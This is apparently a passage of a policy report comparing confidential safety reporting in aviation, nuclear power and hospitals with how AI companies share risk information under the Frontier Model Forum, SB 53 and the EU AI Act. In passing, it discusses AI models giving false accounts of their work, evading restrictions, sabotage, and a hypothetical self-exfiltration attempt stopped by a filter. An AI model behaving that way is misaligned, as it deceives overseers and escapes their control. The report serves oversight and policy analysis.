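Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often thought it would take a breakthrough, for example in judging which research ideas are worth pursuing. All participants at frontier companies said they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and that their leaders encouraged this. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem.

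Field reports that interviewees offered three explanations for this gap. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies, employees see progress first-hand, and the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. These explanations have different implications for how an assessor should treat what insiders say.

| Explanation | Do insiders say what they believe? | Are their beliefs more accurate than outsiders'? |
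|---|---|---|
| Believers join the companies | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Insiders see progress at first hand | Yes | Probably |
| Companies exaggerate | Not always | Not necessarily |

Confidential interviews can help test the third explanation. The insiders still sounded convinced in private, which suggests that most of them weren't knowingly repeating a sales pitch. But employees who hear their company's optimistic forecasts for years can come to sincerely believe them, which would be a shared error.

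Telling the first two explanations apart requires knowing what people believed before they joined. If new recruits already expected rapid progress, selection would explain much of the gap. If they became convinced only after seeing unpublished results, an assessor would have more reason to trust them. The four former employees might have helped because they had seen progress inside the companies but probably had less to lose by doubting it. But they were divided on how clear the path was, and four people are too few to support a conclusion.

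Outsiders may not be fully candid either. One participant said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and an insider thought that academics might fear losing funding. If so, part of the gap between insiders and academics comes from academics sounding more sceptical than they are. An assessor who corrected only the insiders' answers for bias would then get the wrong result.

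### Which milestones came later?

The interviewees also named achievements that would show AI research was becoming automated. Field wrote in August 2026 that AI had reached some of these since the interviews. That would support the researchers who expected rapid progress, but at least one of Field's examples predates the interviews.

| Achievement | Before or after the interviews? |
|---|---|
| Top results in the International Mathematical Olympiad | Before |
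| An AI-written paper that passed peer review at a workshop | Before |
| An AI agent that repeatedly changes code, trains a model and keeps what works | After |

One participant had already cited the Olympiad results in an interview as evidence of how good AI had become. The Japanese company Sakana announced its peer-reviewed workshop paper in March 2025, about five months before the interviews began. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's training set-up is a better example because Field describes it as recent. It resembles a milestone suggested by a nonprofit researcher, who wanted to see an AI system train a language model almost entirely by itself. That researcher had a 7-billion-parameter model in mind, so a smaller demonstration would only partly meet the milestone.

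One insider made a prediction that people can check more precisely. It concerned the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures by how long the tasks take a person. The insider assumed that this length doubles every four months and thought that reaching 40 hours might take five more doublings, or 20 months, which would be roughly the spring of 2027. Anyone can compare this with the outcome without knowing who the insider is, although Field notes that METR's trend is becoming harder to measure because few test tasks take people several days.

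### What insiders say under their own names

By July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed an open statement expressing a similar worry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It had 1,171 signatories at the end of July and 1,224 when Field wrote in August, and later press reports put the number at nearly 1,400. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development, but not to slow development immediately.

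The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI formally endorsed the statement. Employees of these companies were therefore unlikely to be punished for signing, and some may even have felt pressure to sign. Since people could only agree or stay off the list, the number of signatures doesn't show how many employees disagreed, didn't care or never saw the statement.

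Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", which is at least as alarming as anything quoted from the confidential interviews. Public and private views therefore seem to overlap a good deal on the general danger. But the interviews took place almost a year earlier and mostly involved different people. If insiders have become more outspoken since then, they may be less afraid to speak, more worried about AI, or following their leaders.

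Anthropic's survey, *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), found that 91% of its staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve. Any of the three explanations for the gap between companies and universities could also account for this difference. Staff also have a reason to sound optimistic when their employer surveys them about the future of its product, unless they trust that nobody will trace their answers.

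Forecasts from outside the companies can look far more cautious partly because they concern harder milestones. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported forecasts of when AI might outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) said 2047. One person could, without contradiction, expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and this much broader achievement 20 years later. The two surveys therefore don't show how much insiders and outsiders disagree.

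*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This suggests that the worry extends well beyond the people who signed the statement. But AI researchers are a much broader group than frontier company staff, and the result combines support for slowing development with support for stopping it, which is a much stronger proposal.

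### The missing comparison

None of these studies asked the same insiders the same questions both on the record and in confidence. Their results could differ because of who took part, when they answered or what they were asked, so comparing the studies can't show how much confidentiality changed the answers.

Asking each person twice would be an imperfect test, because people remember their first answer and may stick to it to look consistent. An organiser could instead randomly assign insiders to a named or an anonymous version of the same survey. If 300 took part and their risk estimates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two halves would be about 6 points. The Delphi study and the interviews together included 16 current frontier company employees. If they were split into two groups of eight, the margin would be about 25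 points, so even a large effect of anonymity could easily go unnoticed.

For now, an assessor can reasonably conclude that many insiders sincerely worry about AI automating its own development. They say so both in confidence and in public, some in stronger terms than their employers use. Their statements don't show that the worry is correct or what the average insider thinks, and they reveal little about how candid insiders are on more sensitive matters. Asking insiders whether their company's latest model was safe enough to release would be a more informative test of whether anonymity changes their answers.

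## How do other dangerous industries collect knowledge that firms and staff would rather hide?

Aviation, nuclear power and American hospitals all have confidential systems for reporting mistakes. These systems have collected a lot of information that companies and staff might otherwise have kept quiet, but the reports only help prevent harm if someone who can fix the problem acts on them.

The table shows what happens to a report sent to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), or one of the patient safety organisations that work with American hospitals.

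| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers and other staff | Visiting reviewers, and the plants themselves | Staff, usually through their hospital |
| Who sees the names | NASA's analysts, and often the airline | Other plant owners and one insurer | The hospital and its patient safety organisation |
| When the names come off | After analysis | Plants stay named within the industry | Before data go to a national database |
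| Main protection | No penalty for most honest mistakes | Findings stay private | Courts usually can't demand the report |
| What the public sees | Selected reports without names | Almost nothing | National statistics |
| Who acts | Regulator, airports and airlines | The plant's owner | The hospital |

### A near miss that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountaintop near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

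The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting scheme in 1975 and promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them. Pilots and others in aviation still had misgivings about confiding in the agency that could punish them, as *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* recounts. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over licences, to collect the reports instead, and NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976.

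A pilot who has flown below the assigned altitude, for example, can report it to NASA on a form with a strip at the top for their name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen the report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the pilot to clarify something. NASA then removes identifying details, returns the date-stamped strip to the pilot and destroys the original report. The report is confidential at first and then becomes anonymous, so NASA no longer has a name to reveal, even under pressure.

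Most of the analysts are current or former pilots or retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA doesn't let them work for the FAA or an airline while they are analysts. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

The pilot can also use the returned strip to prove that they reported the mistake to NASA within ten days. If the FAA later discovers the mistake from another source, it may still record a violation, but with this proof it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided the violation was accidental and the pilot had no other recorded violation in the previous five years. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and incidents that reveal incompetence. If someone reports a crime or an accident anyway, NASA forwards the report to the authorities with the name still on it.

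### What 2.3 million reports can show

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports, and NASA had used them to send over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports, to organisations that could fix the problem.

NASA can't order anyone to fix anything. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would repaint, enlarge and move a marking that pilots might miss in bad weather. The same year, an FAA office agreed to correct a discrepancy between two charts showing where waiting aircraft should circle. NASA also says that ASRS contributed to bigger changes, such as a 1981 rule against crews chatting during critical parts of a flight, and the development of collision warning systems. NASA acknowledges that nobody can say how many accidents these changes prevented.

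The number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. Suppose pilots make 100 mistakes in a year and report 10% of them. The next year they make 60 but trust the system more and report 30%. Reports rise from 10 to 18 although mistakes have fallen by 40%. In 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, ASRS reports fell by 39%. In 2023 they rose by 11%, which NASA called a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. That may be right, but the count alone can't rule out that there were more mistakes to report.

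The FAA advises against using ASRS data to work out trends, partly because nobody checks most of the reports. It notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurements.

Running ASRS costs about $3 million a year. NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement* projects up to 126,000 reports a year, and at that volume each costs about $24 to process. The cost is low partly because most reports don't get a full analysis. An old InvestigateWest article reported that 20% did.

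About 85% of the reports now reach NASA through airlines that forward them from their own systems. An airline may see a report before NASA does, so the pilot who filed it depends on the airline's promise not to punish pilots for reporting. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* explains that such company programmes generally rest on an agreement between the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA. These agreements can fail. AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program* says that American and Delta once left the programme after union leaders complained that airlines had unfairly punished pilots who disclosed problems.

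Air traffic controllers later got their own protected reporting programme. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*, writes that they then filed far more reports, and that ASRS officials found the reports more candid and detailed. This suggests that protection made controllers more candid, but the evidence for this is the officials' impressions, and there was no comparison group.

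### Warnings about helicopters near Washington

Voluntary reports in aviation don't always lead to corrective action, although *Voluntary Reporting Programs* (Sherry and Philbrick, 2003) claimed that they do. One counterexample is the January 2025 collision between an army helicopter and an airliner near Washington's Reagan National Airport, which killed all 67 people on the two aircraft.

*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) presents the accident investigators' findings on what people could have known before the collision. Staff had filed an average of more than 18 reports a year about close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. Some described helicopters flying above the recommended altitude, and others problems with radio communication. But the reports were spread over several systems, and few of the organisations involved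 knew what data existed. The army's own systems contained no records of near misses.

Radar and similar data showed 5.6 encounters a month in which an aeroplane and a helicopter came within 500 feet of each other, or about 67 a year. Even if every report was about such an encounter, staff reported only about a quarter of these encounters. Price also found that staff in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety issues, despite the protected programme.

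The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that one cause of the accident was the FAA's failure to review helicopter routes and the available data. It also criticised the FAA for not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told reporters that the FAA could have used the voluntary reports "any time", according to FlightGlobal.

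Regulators can also learn too little from companies that report on themselves. Airlines can avoid a civil penalty by disclosing their own violations to the FAA. The US transport department's inspector general found in *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight* that the FAA didn't know the root causes of these violations, partly because it didn't require airlines to identify them.

### Nuclear plants that review one another

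After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that owned American nuclear plants founded INPO to raise safety standards. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so each owner had a reason to care how well the others ran theirs.

INPO inspects each plant for weaknesses, using teams that include staff from other plants. In 1991 it did so about every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO. INPO also analyses accidents and equipment failures and warns other plants that might have the same problem. It has no legal power over plant owners and relies on pressure from their peers. Each plant gets a rating from 1 (best) to 5, and INPO's president presents the ratings to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting.

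Plant owners also have a financial reason to want a good rating. INPO gives its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers damage to plants and the cost of replacing lost electricity. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, reported in 2011 that better ratings led to lower premiums. In 1991, insurers covering harm to the public did not receive the evaluations.

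The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has an unusual arrangement with INPO. In 1990 it told its inspectors at each plant to read INPO's evaluations, but not to copy them, take them away or use them as a basis for regulatory action. Inspectors who learned of a danger could still ask the plant how it had responded. The two organisations remain close, and INPO wrote part of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026.

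American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since INPO began. In 1980 the typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation, and by the late 1990s it usually had none. Plants produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and around 90% in the 2000s. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and plants changed owners. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that deregulation and mergers had improved plants' operating performance by about 10%. Every owner of a nuclear plant joined INPO, so researchers have no comparison group to show how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

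INPO's reviews sometimes had little effect. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees writes that INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. INPO had more influence once the owner was in trouble with a regulator that could close the plant.

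### What INPO keeps from the public

INPO told GAO that publishing its findings would make plant staff less open with reviewers. It also expected owners who feared bad publicity to aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence. In 1990, a federal court ruled that the NRC could keep INPO's event reports secret, partly because breaking its promise of confidentiality would make the NRC less effective.

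Retire Nine Mile One, a citizens' coalition in New York State, complained to a senator that the NRC had handed some of its monitoring to INPO, whose findings the public couldn't see. GAO found some support for this. In 1982 the NRC cut back one type of team inspection because INPO was doing similar work. By 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. But over the previous two years the NRC had published about 180 safety notices and decided not to publish about 12 others because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had done.

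The public could still learn many of the facts. Plant owners have to report certain events to the NRC, which publishes those reports, so INPO's secrecy mainly hid its analysis and its opinion of each plant. The NRC itself has limited access to some INPO material. When asked for INPO's reports on operating experience, the NRC (2019) wrote that its agreement with INPO didn't give it access to the network that held them.

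### Hospital errors and the courts

Doctors may be reluctant to write down exactly how an operation went wrong because the account could help the patient's lawyer. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 tries to remove this deterrent. It lets hospitals send accounts of errors to patient safety organisations, which are mostly private. The Department of Health and Human Services certifies them but doesn't run them.

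If a nurse reports giving a patient the wrong dose, the hospital can investigate and send its analysis to a patient safety organisation. The organisation compares the case with similar ones elsewhere and advises the hospital on how to prevent another error. It can also send data to a national database after removing anything that identifies the people or the hospital. The hospital must not punish the nurse for reporting in good faith, and courts generally can't make anyone hand over the report in a civil case. The patient's medical records aren't protected in this way, and a judge can order the release of a report in some criminal cases.

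Hospitals' reporting systems miss many errors. In 2012 the health department's inspector general compared medical reviewers' findings with hospitals' own incident reports and estimated that staff had reported only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In most of the unreported cases, staff hadn't thought the event was something they should report. Legal protection does little about that, because these staff weren't hiding anything. Hospitals would have to tell them more clearly what to report.

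In 2019 the inspector general reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that nearly all of those found it valuable. But the share of Medicare patients harmed in hospital hardly changed, from 27% in October 2008 to 25% in October 2018. These figures make a large benefit from the law less likely, but they don't show that it failed, because the reviewers' methods differed somewhat between the two years and harm might have risen without the law.

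Courts have disagreed about how much hospitals and pharmacies can withhold. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court let the pharmacy chain Walgreens withhold reports of medication errors from a state regulator investigating three pharmacists. In 2014 Kentucky's highest court ruled that the federal law didn't protect a hospital's incident report if state law required the hospital to write it. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of medical errors, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that a hospital couldn't withhold these records by sending them to a patient safety organisation.

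The federal health department took a similar view in 2016, saying that a hospital couldn't use the law to protect information it had to collect for another purpose, such as reporting to a regulator. Without that limit, a hospital could keep an embarrassing record from a court just by sending it to the right organisation.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. These people know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays them and decides whether to promote them.

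Software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. According to a 2020 report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, at least four of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about this result, and none of them told the agency.

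The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey of such employees from 2016. Of those who responded, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Boeing therefore had a warning two years before the first crash, but a regulator can't act on a survey that only the employer sees.

In 2021 the FAA did its own survey, interviewing 32 of about 1,400 Boeing employees in this role. About a third described problems such as pressure from the company or obstacles to being open with the FAA. With so few interviews, the true share could be from 20% to 52% even if the FAA picked people at random. By then Congress had passed a law that penalises manufacturers for interfering with these employees' work and requires the FAA to approve their appointment.

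### When confidentiality worked

Nobody has run an experiment to find out which features make confidential reporting succeed, but the cases suggest several.

People seem readier to confide in an organisation that can't punish them. The FAA and NASA offered pilots similar leniency, but pilots were warier of the FAA. The Boeing employees could report directly to the regulator but still feared their employer. A reporting system therefore has to protect people from whoever they fear, which is often a manager.

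Reporting should also benefit the person who reports. A pilot who made an honest mistake has good reason to report it to ASRS, because the FAA may find out anyway. Without that risk, the penalty waiver would give pilots much less reason to report. INPO's ratings matter to a plant's owner because they affect the owner's insurance premiums and reputation among other owners.

Secrecy causes less trouble if it covers what people say about an event but not the event itself. The FAA can still investigate a mistake it learns about from radar, and plant owners still have to report events to the NRC. Hospitals ended up in court because they claimed secrecy for records they would have had to keep anyway. It also helps to say in advance what confidentiality doesn't cover, as ASRS does with crimes and accidents, so nobody confesses to something under a promise the organiser can't keep.

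Finally, someone with authority has to read the reports and answer for ignoring them. The FAA didn't act on the warnings near Washington, even though people had been willing to report them.

### Why AI companies are a harder case

The United States has hundreds of thousands of licensed pilots, so calling someone "an airline captain" does little to identify them. But so few people work on frontier AI models that removing the names from a report may not hide who wrote it. Unsigned survey comments carry the same risk.

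ASRS can wait for several pilots to describe the same confusing chart, but there have been few serious AI accidents to compare. A lesson from one model also may not apply to the next, which may arrive within months. Smaller incidents do recur, such as a model giving a false account of its work or trying to get around a restriction. Companies could collect these automatically from their logs, much as radar recorded close calls that nobody reported.

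AI companies also compete more directly than the founders of INPO did. Most electricity companies in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they could help each other without losing customers. An AI company that explains how it fixed a safety problem may help a rival launch sooner.

The reports also differ in content, because pilots mostly describe something that has already happened, often their own mistake, while AI engineers would be forecasting the dangers of their company's next model. ASRS is therefore weak evidence of how candid those forecasts would be, as are the trials of anonymous surveys.

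The regulator behind the reporting system is the hardest part to copy. Some governments now have offices that oversee AI, but none has the FAA's or the NRC's decades of experience with inspections and licences. The FAA can reward a pilot's report by waiving a penalty because it has the power to impose one. If no regulator is likely to penalise an AI company for a mistake, a promise of leniency gives the company little reason to report.

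## How does confidential company knowledge reach AI risk assessments now?

AI companies share confidential knowledge with one another, several governments and a few outside reviewers, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. They mostly share documents, test results and access to models. Employees decide for themselves what to report only when they act as whistleblowers, and whistleblower laws protect reports of dangers and broken rules better than they protect an engineer's estimate of next year's risks.

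| Channel | Who receives the information | Who decides to pass it on | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | The company | General descriptions |
| Government testing | UK and US agencies | The company | Some results |
| Outside review | Reviewers the company has chosen | The company | A redacted report and sometimes a review |
| International AI Safety Report | Anyone | The company, by publishing | All the evidence |
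| California's SB 53 | A state emergency office | The law | Safety policies and yearly totals |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | The law | Sometimes a summary |
| Whistleblowing | Authorities or managers | The employee | Usually nothing |

### Exchange between companies

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about dangers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is among them. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

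1. Flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.
2. Threats to models, such as a group that is trying to steal or manipulate one.
3. Dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting without human control.

Members may use what they learn only for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. These include improving their own tests and fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

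The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had shared information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also developed test data for biology and cybersecurity questions that could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose. The update doesn't include the number of items shared or the names of the companies that shared them, so readers can't tell how often members share information or whether most of it comes from one company.

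The Forum has not announced any penalty for a member that shares false information. Members can test a jailbreak themselves and would soon notice if it didn't work, but they can't check a rival's claim that its unreleased model lacks a dangerous capability.

The Forum thinks voluntary channels suit near misses better than legal reporting duties. It fears that broad duties would swamp regulators with minor reports, and that companies would share less with one another if they then had to report whatever they shared. But the exchange doesn't yet include any government, although the Forum is exploring this, so six companies could know about a near miss that no regulator has heard of.

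Rival companies can also share their knowledge publicly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Competitors have good reason to look hard for faults, but these models were already publicly available, so the tests revealed little about what either company was still developing.

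### Government testers

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their major new models before and after release. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and seems to have renamed it again since, because an October 2026 notice from the National Security Agency refers to a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by voluntary agreement. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

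Testers who can use a model don't have to rely entirely on what the company tells them. In 2025 the American testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI wrote that it had fixed the flaws within one business day, and the public learned of them only after that.

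The company still chooses which model to hand over and what to explain about it. Knowingly making a materially false statement to the US government is a crime under a general federal law, even in a voluntary arrangement. But a company that has no duty to disclose a fact can usually withhold it.

American intelligence officials may be examining AI models far more closely than the published agreements suggest. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei doesn't name the models or say what was wrong with them. If the report is right, the government has made some of its most important judgements about AI risk without publishing any version of them.

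### Outside reviewers and redaction

Some companies let outsiders read documents that they don't publish in full. In October 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4 might carry out sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the argument. Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy has required regular risk reports. In some circumstances it also requires Anthropic to show outside reviewers a version with few or no redactions, and the reviewers then publish their opinion of the report's reasoning.

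Redacting a single number can hide how strong a company's evidence is. Suppose a company reports that its monitoring caught every attempt by a model to break the rules, but redacts the number of attempts. If it caught three out of three, the monitoring might still miss up to 63% of attempts (with 95% confidence). If it caught 300 out of 300, it probably misses no more than 1%. Only a reviewer who sees the number can distinguish these cases.

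Reviewers depend on the company for access, and a company that dislikes a review can choose someone else next time. Reviewers may notice that two documents contradict each other, but they have no power to search for a document the company hasn't mentioned. If the company misleads them, the main penalty is a damaging review.

The White House wants outside checks to become normal practice. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for each company that trains frontier models to have internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from all of them. Mascellino mentions no duty to show the auditor's findings to the government or the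 public. The accord creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### Published evidence in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing many governments have to a shared assessment of AI risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and a panel of advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations oversees it. The second edition came out in February 2026.

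The report cites sources that readers can look up, including test results that companies publish with their models. Company staff have been able to comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. An insider who thinks a passage is too optimistic can tell the writers so, but they can't cite an unpublished result to justify changing it.

Because the report relies on published evidence, it can't take account of new results until companies announce them. Work on the first edition finished on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, which was much better at programming and scientific reasoning than earlier models. Bengio had to add a note before the report came out in January 2025. If a company publishes a false figure, the writers can correct it in a later edition but can't penalise the company.

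### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law to require safety reports from frontier AI companies. Most of its duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

These companies must publish a safety policy and, with each new model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Officials can therefore learn something about models that nobody outside the company can use.

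Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. With so few companies covered, it may have to keep the summary vague to avoid revealing which company had an incident.

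A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The law prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that makes $20 billion a year.

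### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act but has to show its compliance another way.

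Signatories give the AI Office a detailed risk report for each model, usually by the time they put the model on the European market. They may redact it only if national security law requires them to. They also have to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out commercial secrets.

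The code's deadline for a first incident report depends on what happened.

| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious security breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers for giving false or misleading answers to a formal request for information, among other grounds. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to examine it.

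### What the reporting duties miss

Suppose a model tries to copy itself out of the company during ordinary work and a filter stops it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can tell one another about the attempt but don't have to. California requires the company to report it only if the model deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attempt probably isn't a reportable incident under the EU code because the model didn't get out and nobody was harmed, but the company might have to mention it in its next risk report.

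Much of the required reporting also may not apply to a shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI never released it, so California's duty to publish a report with each new model didn't apply, and neither did the EU code's deadline for a risk report. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risks of using the model internally, it should have sent California a summary. But that summary would give the company's conclusion and might omit the failure rates or the views of the people who ran the tests.

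None of these duties requires a company to record disagreement among its staff. If eight engineers put the chance of a serious accident at 5% and two put it at 40%, the company could report that it considers the risk low, and that might be a fair summary of what most of them think. Officials who read only that report wouldn't know that two engineers disagreed, so they couldn't ask them why.

### The right to warn

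In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six withheld their names. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. They asked companies for four commitments, which later laws have partly turned into legal rights.

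| What the letter asked for | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| No contracts that forbid criticism about risks | Bans contracts that stop some staff reporting dangers to authorities | Contracts can't remove the right to make a protected report |
| An anonymous way to raise concerns | Large developers must offer one internally | The AI Office has had an online tool since November 2025 |
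| A culture of open criticism | No such duty | The code asks signatories to encourage staff to raise concerns |
| Freedom to go public if other routes fail | Not in SB 53 | Sometimes, if the concern is about a breach of the law |

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk. They can report this to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. An engineer who believes there is a 20% chance of a serious accident within five years can't be sure that this is specific enough.

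Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former employees. They can go public if the authorities don't respond properly in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. Engineers in San Francisco can also report to the AI Office, but a European court may be unable to help them if their American employer dismisses them.

People who honestly report something that turns out to be wrong generally keep their protection if they had reasonable grounds to believe it. EU countries must penalise anyone who knowingly makes a false report.

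SB 53 doesn't list academics or independent assessors among the people an employee can safely tell, and the European rules mainly protect reports to the employer or the authorities. An insider who tells the organiser of a Delphi panel about a failed test would therefore have to rely on the organiser's promise of confidentiality.

### The encryption weaknesses

In 2026, AI companies told the US government about a danger months before they told the public. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. According to VandeHei, the companies had been talking privately with the government since the summer. At least Anthropic and OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected.

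The public found out in stages:

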